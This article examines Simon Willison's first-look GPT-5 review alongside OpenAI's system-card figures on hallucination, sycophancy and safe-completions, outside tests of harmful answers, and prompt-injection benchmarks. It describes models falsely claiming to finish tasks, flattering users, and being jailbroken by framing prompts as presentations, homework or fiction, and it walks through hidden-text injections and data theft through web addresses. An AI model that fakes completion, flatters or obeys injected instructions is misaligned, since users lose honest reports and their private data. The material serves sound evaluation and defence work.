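# Simon Willison's first-look review of GPT-5 (August 2025)

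## The review and what two weeks of use showed

GPT-5 is a family of large language models that the American company OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Such models learn from enormous quantities of text to predict how a piece of text continues, which lets them answer questions, write computer code and hold a conversation. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison published a review of GPT-5 the same day, after using preview versions for two weeks and reading OpenAI's account of its own safety tests. He found GPT-5 competent but not a dramatic leap. He also reported OpenAI's claims that it made fewer false statements and flattered its users less, and he warned that prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, remained unsolved.

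Some of those claims come from OpenAI's measurements, and others from attacks that outside teams staged. The overall verdict comes from Willison's own use, so it matters who he is, how he got the model and what he did with it.

Willison describes himself in *About me* as an independent open source developer who writes about language models and AI security. He has kept his blog since 2002, helped create the website-building toolkit Django, and coined the term "prompt injection". He also created LLM, a command-line program for working with language models.

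Language models read and write text in tokens, each of which may be a word or part of one, and companies charge developers by the token. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps consist of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI mostly hides from the user but bills as output. Most people use OpenAI's models through the ChatGPT app. Developers who want to use a model in their own software call it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

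A system card is a document an AI company publishes when it releases a model, describing the model and reporting its safety tests. Hacker News is a discussion site for programmers, and frontpage reproduces its thread on the review. Willison wrote in that thread that system cards used to cover training more, but that companies have become increasingly secretive about it.

### The preview event

Willison (2025) described his access in a short separate note on launch day. OpenAI had invited him to a "preview event" at its headquarters, where he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video release waiver. Developers Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang, who writes as swyx, also attended. OpenAI gave all five early access and paid them to spend a couple of hours experimenting with the models while a professional crew filmed them. The video went up on YouTube on launch day.

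The review's first sentence links to Willison's disclosures page, where he states that he has not accepted payments from companies that sell language models, except for this event. Such companies often give him previews and free API credits. He writes that OpenAI asked for no control over what he wrote afterwards, apart from keeping to its embargo. He had announced the page before the event, on 23 June, calling his credibility "one of my most valuable assets" (Willison, 2025).

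The conditions of the preview affect how much weight to give Willison's verdict, though they don't discredit the review. OpenAI chose who saw the model early and was making promotional material with them. The embargo kept Willison from checking his impressions against those of ordinary users before he published. OpenAI also changed the preview models several times during the two weeks, which Willison later said made it harder for him to evaluate the model that launched.

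However, Willison published GPT-5's failures alongside its successes and dismissed the system card's section on prompt injection as "pretty weak sauce". One Hacker News reader still told him to "shill harder" after he commented that language models used to be bad at spell-checking, though that comment hardly promoted GPT-5.

### Competence without a leap

In *GPT-5*, Willison (2025) concluded that the model is "just good at stuff". It had become his default for everyday work. It rarely made mistakes, and he had never wanted to rerun a prompt on a different model to get a better result. He wrote that it was not a dramatic departure from other language models.

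One commenter in the thread on frontpage complained that two years of talk had promised something world-shattering. Willison replied that he had wanted models that do what existing models do, but more reliably, and had got exactly that. He preferred tools that extend what people can do over the usual idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he took to mean systems that replace people at economically valuable work. With that preference, he could be content with a release that disappointed someone waiting for AGI.

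Ben Hylak, who had the same early access, praised GPT-5 much more strongly. In Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On*, also published on launch day, he called it "the closest to AGI we've ever been". His evidence came mostly from programming. Neither o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had been able to resolve a set of conflicting software packages. GPT-5 searched the project's folders, took notes on which package required which, and edited the right lines on the first attempt. Hylak also found it worse at writing than OpenAI's older GPT-4.5.

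The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Hylak judged the model by the hardest coding problems he had, while Willison judged it by his usual work. A model can get much better at hard problems without feeling very different in everyday use.

### The line-up and what it cost

In ChatGPT, a router picked which model answered each message. Willison explained that the API offered a simpler choice of three sizes (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), each with four reasoning levels (low, medium, high and a new minimal level). The models accepted up to 272,000 tokens of text or image input and produced up to 128,000 tokens of text, including reasoning tokens. The full model's knowledge stopped at 30 September 2024 and that of the smaller two at 30 May 2024. Some Hacker News readers doubted that a dozen combinations of size and level counted as simple, while others replied that the order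 of the sizes and levels was at least obvious.

OpenAI's system card uses the name gpt-5-main for ChatGPT's fast model, which succeeded GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking for its reasoning model, which succeeded o3.

Willison called the pricing "aggressively competitive" and compiled a table of 21 entries to support the point. A selection, in US dollars per million tokens at launch:

| Model | Input | Output |
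|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.25 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| o3 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (under 200,000 tokens) | 1.25 | 10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.00 | 75.00 |

GPT-5 cost half as much as GPT-4o for input and the same for output, but some tasks still cost more on GPT-5 because its reasoning tokens are billed as output. Suppose a developer sends 10,000 tokens of input, and GPT-5 uses 2,000 reasoning tokens to produce a 500-token answer. The input costs $0.0125 and the 2,500 output tokens cost $0.025, for a total of $0.0375. GPT-4o, which does no such reasoning, costs $0.025 for the input and $0.005 for an answer of the same length, for a total of $0.03, so GPT-5 costs 25% more for this task.

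The break-even point in this example is 1,250 reasoning tokens, or one for every eight input tokens. With no reasoning tokens, GPT-5 would cost $0.0175. Willison warned that most prompts would use more output tokens than on GPT-4o unless users set reasoning to minimal. He also noted a 90% discount on input that the API had processed in the previous few minutes, which matters for chat programs because they resend the whole conversation with every message.

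The difficulty applies to other models too. Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* said price per token was becoming a less relevant measure, because reasoning models can use more than ten times as many tokens to answer a question.

### Pelicans and a missorted table

Willison has for some time given new models the same unusual request: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is an image format that describes shapes in code, so a model that outputs only text must specify where the wheels, frame and legs go without seeing the picture.

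GPT-5, at its default medium reasoning level, drew a bicycle with spokes, pedals and a correctly shaped frame, and a pelican with a proper beak and legs that reached the pedals. Willison thought the bicycle was one of the best he had seen from a model. GPT-5 mini gave the pelican two necks, and GPT-5 nano drew the bicycle as two circles and some stray black lines.

The order matches what the models' sizes would suggest, but the test consists of one drawing per model, judged by Willison alone. His later posts show how little the test can establish, because a more expensive model and a newer one drew no better. In October, Willison recorded in *31 posts tagged “gpt-5”* that the much more expensive GPT-5 pro took over six minutes and 9,205 output tokens to draw a pelican that cost $1.10. Half the spokes were missing from each wheel, and the picture was no more elaborate than the far cheaper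 one from GPT-5. The drawings from GPT-5.1 in November struck him as a step backwards, again because of the spokes.

A more routine test, sorting Willison's price table, was more informative. GPT-5 placed Amazon's Nova Micro as more expensive than GPT-5 nano, although Nova Micro was cheaper. Willison fixed the error by telling it to "construct the table in Python and sort it there". A language model that writes out a sorted list directly predicts each row in turn, whereas a Python program compares the numbers. Willison caught the mistake because he knew the prices, and he knew the remedy because he has worked with these systems for years.

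### The argument over hallucination

OpenAI claimed large reductions in GPT-5's hallucinations, which are cases where a model presents invented material as fact. Willison wrote that he had "not spotted a single hallucination yet" in his own use. He added that the same had recently been true for him with Claude 4 and o3, and that hallucination was a much smaller problem with 2025's models.

Readers objected within hours. In the thread on frontpage, one wrote that Claude 4 hallucinated daily on small, isolated questions, and later explained that the most common case was made-up function names in code. Another had rewritten a four-page document from the first person into the third and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to find any remaining first-person passages. The model listed sentences containing "they" and "them", then responded when challenged that these were third person. A third reader, a researcher,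 had asked for help with a paper's abstract and got back numbers that were not in the draft, even after forbidding new ones. Most of these complaints were about earlier models because GPT-5 had just come out, but Willison's claim had covered those models too.

He replied that the pronoun case was a "dumb error" and narrowed "hallucination" to mean a false statement about the world, such as naming the wrong winner of a championship. He cited a new survey paper whose introduction seemed to match his definition. The researcher pointed out that the paper's formal definition was much broader. Under that definition, a model hallucinates when its output for some input differs from the correct one, which includes the pronoun error.

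Willison then polled his Twitter followers on what "hallucination" means. About 85% of some 1,900 voters chose "fabricated facts". When he asked in a second poll whether "there are 3 Bs in blueberry" counted as a hallucination, the early votes were 41% yes and 59% no. He concluded that he should avoid the word.

Willison's working habits were a bigger problem than the definition. A reader suggested that he had developed an intuition for asking questions in ways that produced fewer hallucinations, and he agreed. He does not ask a model without web search for links or citations. For facts he uses models that can search, and for code he uses tools that run what the model has written, so that an invented function produces an error and the model corrects it before he looks. Another reader said this amounted to filtering the hallucinations out and then reporting that there were none. Willison accepted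 most of that too, and said he had put his original point "very clumsily".

Willison updated the review with the narrower definition and the admission that an experienced user avoids the prompts that cause trouble. He wrote there that models "make mistakes all the time!" The correction is a good one, and it greatly changes the meaning of the original sentence, from a remark about the models to one about a skilled person using them with search and code execution switched on.

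### What his use can and cannot show

Willison's clean record with GPT-5 ended on 29 August when, by his account, he asked it to extract the text from a photograph of a newspaper article and got back a transcription "full of hallucinated details". Claude Opus 4.1 handled the same image far more accurately, though with some mistakes, and Google's Gemini 2.5 also clearly beat GPT-5. Willison was now using "hallucinated" in the wider sense, which includes errors about a document the model has been given. Three weeks earlier, he had declined to count GPT-5's similar errors with pronouns as hallucinations.

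A week later, on 6 September, he reported the opposite experience in a post that called GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model in ChatGPT, "shockingly good at search". He wrote that the old advice against using chatbots as search engines no longer applied, though he still checked what the model found before sharing it.

These reports are decent evidence that GPT-5 suited Willison's work, except for reading text out of images, but they provide very little evidence of how often it misleads other people. He kept no formal count of errors and didn't say how many prompts he used. He could report only the mistakes he noticed, on questions he had chosen partly because they were safe. Even a formal count could miss occasional errors, because a model that gets one factual answer in a hundred wrong still has about a 5% chance of answering 300 in a row correctly.

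The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's experience, which Willison quoted in September, shows how much the user contributes. Aaronson gave GPT-5 Thinking a research problem and after five minutes received an answer that was confident, plausible and "(I could tell) wrong". Someone who couldn't spot the error would have accepted that answer. Aaronson explained the error to the model, and after a few more rounds it helped him get unstuck.

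### The other testers after the release

At least one of the five developers, Theo Browne, changed his mind. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, he loved the preview, but many people hated the released model and some of them called him a shill. He responded with a video saying that the GPT-5 then available was not the one he had tested. Shawn Wang's publication Latent Space also noted that Browne "changed tune post release".

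Browne's explanation is plausible, given that the preview models kept changing. Birchtree suggests instead that being part of the launch had amplified his enthusiasm, whatever he believed. Both could be true, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the preview to find out how much each contributed. The public reaction isn't a clean comparison either. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thezvi noted that it was often unclear whether people were reacting to GPT-5, its router or GPT-5 Thinking, and that much of what they complained about changed soon after release. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* repeated a warning from launch day that the day a model comes out is the worst day to review it, because too much is still unknown.

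Wang did not change his mind. In a September post on Latent Space, he attributed the negative first reactions to people who had not used GPT-5 for real work. During the filming, it had solved a problem in his code that dozens of hours with Anthropic's Claude Code had not fixed, by adding logging and having him report the results. But he also concluded that testers needed better checks than their favourite one-off prompts, including Willison's pelican test, and he set up a blind comparison in which maintainers of real software projects rate the work of different models.

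Willison had promised less than Browne, so he had less to retract. He kept using GPT-5 as his main model after its release. In January 2026 he described a sudden jump in models' ability to solve harder coding problems, but he dated it to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from the end of 2025, rather than to GPT-5.

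## What OpenAI's own tests measured: false statements, flattery and safe-completions

Willison largely quoted the system card for OpenAI's claims about hallucination, sycophancy and refusals, and gave none of the figures behind them. OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and language models graded many of the answers. The tests can still provide evidence on whether GPT-5 makes fewer errors than the models it replaced, which Willison's two weeks of use could not settle.

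### False statements with and without search

For its main hallucination test, OpenAI gave the models prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and let them browse the web. A grading model, which could also search the web, checked the factual claims in each answer and marked errors as major or minor. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these reductions:

| Comparison | Share of claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error |
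|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking against o3 | 65% lower | 78% fewer |
| gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | 26% lower | 44% fewer |

The larger reductions belong to the reasoning model. The fast model, which OpenAI expected to answer most questions in ChatGPT, improved much less.

OpenAI asked people to judge the same claims, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. When they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. Disagreement on one claim in four makes any absolute error rate doubtful, but the comparison between models is more reliable. If the grader wrongly flags some true claims at random, it does so for both models, and the real gap is wider than the measured one. The comparison could still unfairly favor a newer model if its mistakes are harder to spot, because the grader would miss more of them. OpenAI reports only one agreement figure,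 which isn't enough to rule this out.

A second test used two public sets of open-ended prompts. LongFact has prompts for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, and FActScore has prompts for biographies. OpenAI used o3 to list the claims in each answer and separate copies of o3 to check them on the web in batches of ten. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether or not the models could browse while answering.

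The gain was much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers, which the models answered without web access:

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| o3 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| o4-mini | 0.24 | 0.75 |

If both columns are shares of all the questions, o3 attempted nearly every question and gpt-5-thinking declined about 5%. gpt-5-thinking got hardly any more questions right than o3, but it guessed a little less. The smaller models differ far more in this respect. gpt-5-thinking-mini got slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini, but its hallucination rate was about a third as high because it declined much more often.

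Even with browsing off, gpt-5-thinking did far better than o3 on the open-ended prompts, so browsing alone doesn't explain why it improved so little on SimpleQA. A likely reason is that a model writing a biography can leave out details it is unsure of, whereas a SimpleQA question is about one particular fact.

Willison noticed no hallucinations from GPT-5, which fits these results given how he used the models. But his experience can't confirm the improvement, because he hadn't noticed any from o3 either, and o3's claims contained errors nearly three times as often as gpt-5-thinking's in OpenAI's main test.

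OpenAI's later *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the hallucination rate of ChatGPT's fast default model on SimpleQA rose slightly, from 0.49 in the 15 August version to 0.52 in the 3 October version. GPT-4o had the same rate of 0.52 in the original card, so the newer model no longer had a visible advantage over it on this test.

By April 2026 OpenAI was using harder examples, taken from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that each claim from GPT-5.5 was 23% more likely to be correct than one from GPT-5.4, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per answer. Any hallucination figure that counts claims, including the 65% for gpt-5-thinking, may therefore overstate the drop in answers with errors, although OpenAI also found a large fall in gpt-5-thinking answers with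 major errors.

### Flattery after the April rollback

OpenAI had a recent reason to work on sycophancy. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to training. The models write responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

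OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it launched the update. Its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), who had criticised the company's first statement as "relatively thin", welcomed this fuller account and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

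For GPT-5, OpenAI made sycophancy part of the training itself. It took conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, gave each of the model's responses a score for how sycophantic it was, and used that score as a reward signal. In a later test on a fixed set of messages that might tempt a model to flatter, OpenAI scored GPT-4o at 0.145, gpt-5-main at 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking at 0.040, where lower is better. (The system card's text gives the first two scores in the wrong order, but its table has them right.)

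A model trained to lower a score will usually lower it, so the fixed test alone is weak evidence that people got franker advice. OpenAI's early live tests are stronger evidence. In a random sample of responses to real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This comparison measured sycophancy directly, whereas the live test in April had mostly measured whether users liked the model. But OpenAI called the results preliminary, and its system card doesn't explain what counted as sycophantic.

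The score also left out some of the most serious cases. OpenAI wrote in the card that it was still working out how to measure emotional dependence and mental distress. In October, it published two tests of those areas, run on the August and October versions of the default model. The share of acceptable answers rose from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance, and from 0.273 to 0.926 on conversations where the user showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores don't describe ordinary use. But a model with a low sycophancy score could still respond badly to someone losing touch with reality.

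Landymore wrote in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that OpenAI made ChatGPT more sycophantic again after users complained about losing GPT-4o's warmth, but he cited no measurement. If he is right, the launch figures apply to a version that most people used only briefly.

Some outside evidence favours GPT-5. HumaneBench uses hundreds of realistic scenarios to test whether models protect users' well-being, a broader question than flattery. According to BambooHR's *AI Chatbot Safety Guardrails are a 'Thin Veneer,' New Study Finds*, GPT-5 scored highest in its default state and was one of only four models that still protected users' well-being when instructed to disregard it.

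### Admitting that a task has failed

OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Willison highlighted the most familiar case, in which models "pretend they've completed a task that defeated them". To discourage this, OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks it could not fully complete, such as coding jobs without the network access they needed or questions about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

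On tests that resembled the training, gpt-5-thinking gave far fewer deceptive answers than o3. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% and 11%.

The improvement in ordinary use was smaller. OpenAI ran a monitor over the models' hidden reasoning in a large set of conversations resembling real use, and it flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 2.1% for a near-final gpt-5-thinking. On a separate internal set of examples, about one flag in five was a false alarm, and the monitor missed about one deceptive case in six. The fall by more than half is decent evidence of progress, but in April 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 showed some kinds of deceptive behaviour more often than GPT-5.4 and others less often.

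### What the safe-completions paper adds

Willison wrote that readers should expect GPT-5 to answer but leave out harmful content, instead of giving "straight up refusals". He said he had not yet read OpenAI's paper on the method. His description is right for one kind of request, but GPT-5 still refuses others.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in older training, which taught a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. The researchers worded the same question to o3 in two ways, asking how to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise, including a parts list, but refused the blunter version outright. Safe-completion training instead teaches the model to judge the answer it is about to give.

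In the first stage, OpenAI shows a reasoning model the safety policy along with each request and has it choose between three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe-completion, which gives general guidance without usable detail, when the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it
- a refusal with redirection, which declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives, when even a partial answer would be unsafe

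OpenAI then removes the policy text and trains the new model on the requests and responses, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, where the model tries out responses and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. Two graders score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and the other for safety (s), and the reward is their product:

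r = h × s

Some invented scores for a request about a dangerous chemical process show the effect:

| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer with a mild violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The full answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and the bare refusal gets very little. The safe partial answer gets far more than either. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer alternative, so a good refusal can also get a high reward.

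The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. A mild violation lowers the model's reward, but enough extra helpfulness can make up for it. The formula doesn't prevent this, so how often it happens depends on how severely the safety grader marks borderline answers.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a usable guide. If a user says they intend to blow up a building, the model should refuse even information it would normally give. On the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give any figures. It pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

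### How the method did in OpenAI's comparisons

The cleanest evidence comes from two experimental OpenAI models that differed only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training. Yuan and colleagues tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each prompt, and used a reasoning model to grade the answers. Safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on clearly harmless or malicious ones. The one exception was a small drop in safety on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, which the researchers attribute in a footnote to lower-severity failures.

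Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and an answer offering only safety information scores 2, so a model can gain a point by refusing more informatively.

OpenAI also compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 and found the newer model safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Among unsafe answers to questions about dangerous biology, graders rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of gpt-5-thinking's answers and 42.7% of o3's. But the two models also differ in design, training data and general ability, so the improvement can't all be attributed to safe-completions.

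Human reviewers then compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They didn't know which model had written which answer, and OpenAI didn't show them its policy.

| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental pair: safe-completion against refusal | 0.90 against 0.87 | 0.53 against 0.30 |
| gpt-5-thinking against o3 | 0.90 against 0.85 | 0.56 against 0.32 |

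The safety gains are modest and the helpfulness gains are large. The authors describe the experimental pair as matched on safety. On these figures, the strongest case for safe-completions is that they make a model more useful without making it less safe. Reviewers still judged about one answer in ten unsafe.

### Outside tests of harmful answers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, judged GPT-5 much more harshly in October 2025. It sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%). GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of cases, against 9% for GPT-4o. CCDH blamed the new training, which it claimed prevents unsafe answers less well than the old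 refusals did, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025).

The gap in harmful answers is weaker evidence than the headlines implied. If the two models were equally likely to give a harmful answer, two separate samples of 120 would still differ by this much about 15% of the time. The gap in follow-ups is far too large to be chance, but harder to interpret. CCDH saw the follow-ups as an attempt to keep users engaged. Some may result from safe-completion training, which rewards a model for suggesting alternatives, as GPT-5 did when it offered a checklist. Offers of further help are welcome to someone planning a fireworks display but can be dangerous in a conversation about self-harm.

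CCDH and OpenAI tested different things, so CCDH's findings don't directly contradict OpenAI's paper. The paper compares GPT-5 with o3, while CCDH compared it with GPT-4o. The paper breaks down its results by wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and private information, but not separately for suicide or eating disorders. CCDH also counted an answer as harmful even if it came with a warning. Safe-completions often combine general information with a caution, so some would pass OpenAI's graders but fail CCDH's test.

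OpenAI's own material contained signs of the same weakness. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, tested gpt-5-thinking before release and found it generally as safe as o3 or safer. But OpenAI reports that Microsoft also found room for improvement in how the model responded to some people who seemed to be in mental or emotional distress.

Landymore reports OpenAI's reply that CCDH had used the API, which lacks ChatGPT's extra safeguards, and that the study predated improvements made in early October. Both points are fair. On OpenAI's own tests, the share of acceptable answers to requests for self-harm instructions rose from 0.805 to 0.890 between the August and October versions. But CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers had also obtained harmful answers in ChatGPT itself. They posed as a 13-year-old girl on 16 September and sometimes got past the model's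 resistance by adding "This is for a presentation".

A month after CCDH's comparison, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT and its main rivals had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. It still judged them unsafe for teenagers' mental health support because they consistently failed to recognise other conditions.

CCDH, by then calling itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested ChatGPT again in late 2026 using four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports harmful answers to 41% of 120 prompts. The researchers then retried the prompts that ChatGPT had handled safely, presenting them as homework or fiction, for example. About seven in ten of these now got harmful answers, raising the total to 82%. When asked for the zero-calorie meal plan, ChatGPT said it could not create one and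 then supplied one as a hypothetical example.

OpenAI's objection about the API doesn't apply to this test, but the test concerns ChatGPT more than a year after GPT-5's release. The drop from 53% to 41% doesn't measure progress, since the first study used the API and the second used teenagers' accounts. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed and some got worse with the new mode. The institute rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18.

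## What the prompt injection tests showed

Safe-completions address harmful requests from users. In a prompt injection, the user's request is usually ordinary, and the unwanted instructions come from someone else. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a page of pancake recipes, and the page's author has added a line in white text on a white background telling any AI that reads it to finish with a limerick about syrup. The injection has worked if the summary ends with a limerick.

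A limerick is harmless, but if the assistant can also read the user's email and open web addresses, a similar hidden line could make it send private messages to a stranger. This weakness exists because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the recipe page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers separate the parts, but nothing forces the model to treat them differently. Willison has written about research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models are influenced more by a passage's style than by its markers. When the researchers reworded their attacks to sound less like the privileged text they imitated, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would see no change in meaning.

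Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and poorly written software runs them. In both cases, a program joins trusted instructions to untrusted text and then can't reliably tell them apart. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break its maker's rules, because the two attacks have different victims. A successful jailbreak gives the user text that the model's maker wanted to withhold, whereas prompt injection makes an application act against the people who rely on it, and the damage grows with the access they have given it.

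Gpt-5-thinking did far worse on prompt injection than on jailbreaking, which is why developers shouldn't confuse the two. On OpenAI's jailbreak test, which added known jailbreaks to requests for banned content, the model gave safe answers at least 99.5% of the time in every category.

### Two tests that the review ran together

Willison called the system card's section on prompt injection "weak sauce". He reported a 56.8% attack success rate for gpt-5-thinking when attackers could try up to ten times. He found this impressive compared with the other models' scores, but also "a strong signal that prompt injection continues to be an unsolved problem". He told developers not to assume their applications were safe just because the models had improved.

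Willison introduced the figure by quoting a sentence about two outside groups that had spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT, and he presented it as "their chart", but it came from a different test. According to OpenAI's system card, the two groups attacked ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to other services such as a user's email, and the safeguards around them. They reported 47 findings, including 10 notable issues. OpenAI changed its safeguards and its handling of connectors before release and planned more work on other risks. It gave no success rate for the two groups' test.

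The chart shows a benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran on the model alone, so the 56.8% figure doesn't reflect any protection from ChatGPT's other safeguards. It is a poor estimate of the risk to ChatGPT users, but more useful to developers who build on the API and have to supply their own safeguards. The chart also omits gpt-5-main, the fast model in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main had got worse at a related skill, following the higher-ranking instruction when a user's message conflicts with it.

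Willison's description, "weak sauce", was a little unfair to the defences in the system card. OpenAI had trained its models to ignore instructions in web pages and connector content, and tested them against injections in web pages read during research, the output of other tools, and coding tasks. It also added a protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. An attacker can steal data by getting an assistant to open a web address that contains it. To prevent this, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of pages once it has used a connector, so the attacker's server never receives a request. Willison's review doesn't mention this measure, although he later praised OpenAI for a feature that works on the same principle.

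### What the 56.8% counts

The chart uses the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes how they built it from a public contest held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave in 44 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, the model is a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker has to obtain another patient's details. In another, the model sells insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial, and the attacker has to make it charge $350.

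More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The researchers filtered these with a stricter grading model and kept up to five attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 4,700 in total. Each of these had already beaten at least one model, so the collection is much more dangerous than a random sample of the attempts. According to OpenAI's system card, the attacks on gpt-5-thinking came from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack platform, so some may not have been part of this fixed collection.

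The chart gives the attack success rate at k, which is the share of targeted harmful behaviours that an attacker triggers at least once in k attempts. Willison wrote that more than half of the attacks "got through", but the rate counts behaviours rather than individual attacks, so a behaviour triggered only on the tenth attempt counts the same as one triggered on the first. With one behaviour per scenario, 56.8% is 25 of the 44 behaviours.

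Most individual attacks failed. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This comes to 56.8% when p is about 8%, or one success in twelve attempts. In his description of the chart, Willison puts the success rate on a single attempt at about 6%, estimated from the bar's height.

The formula is only a rough guide, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's attack success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten, which is fairly close, but 99% after a hundred. Still, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts does far better than one who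 stops at ten, where OpenAI's chart ends. In the ART study, most models had failed in nearly every scenario after a hundred attempts.

The benchmark mixes direct attacks, which the user types into the chat, with indirect ones hidden in material the model reads. In the contest, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. A combined figure could understate a model's weakness to indirect attacks, which threaten people making ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe to be summarised. Some of the direct attacks, such as those seeking malicious code, are closer to what Willison calls jailbreaking.

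Willison made one outright slip. He wrote that Claude 3.7 scored in the 60s and every other rival scored 70% or more. In fact o3, the model that gpt-5-thinking replaced, scored 62.7%, slightly better than either version of Claude 3.7. These are some of the chart's figures, with the single-attempt rates estimated by eye:

| Model | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | about 6% | 56.8% |
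| o3 | about 13% | 62.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | about 17% | 63.6% |
| o4-mini | about 17% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | about 28% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 47% | 92.2% |

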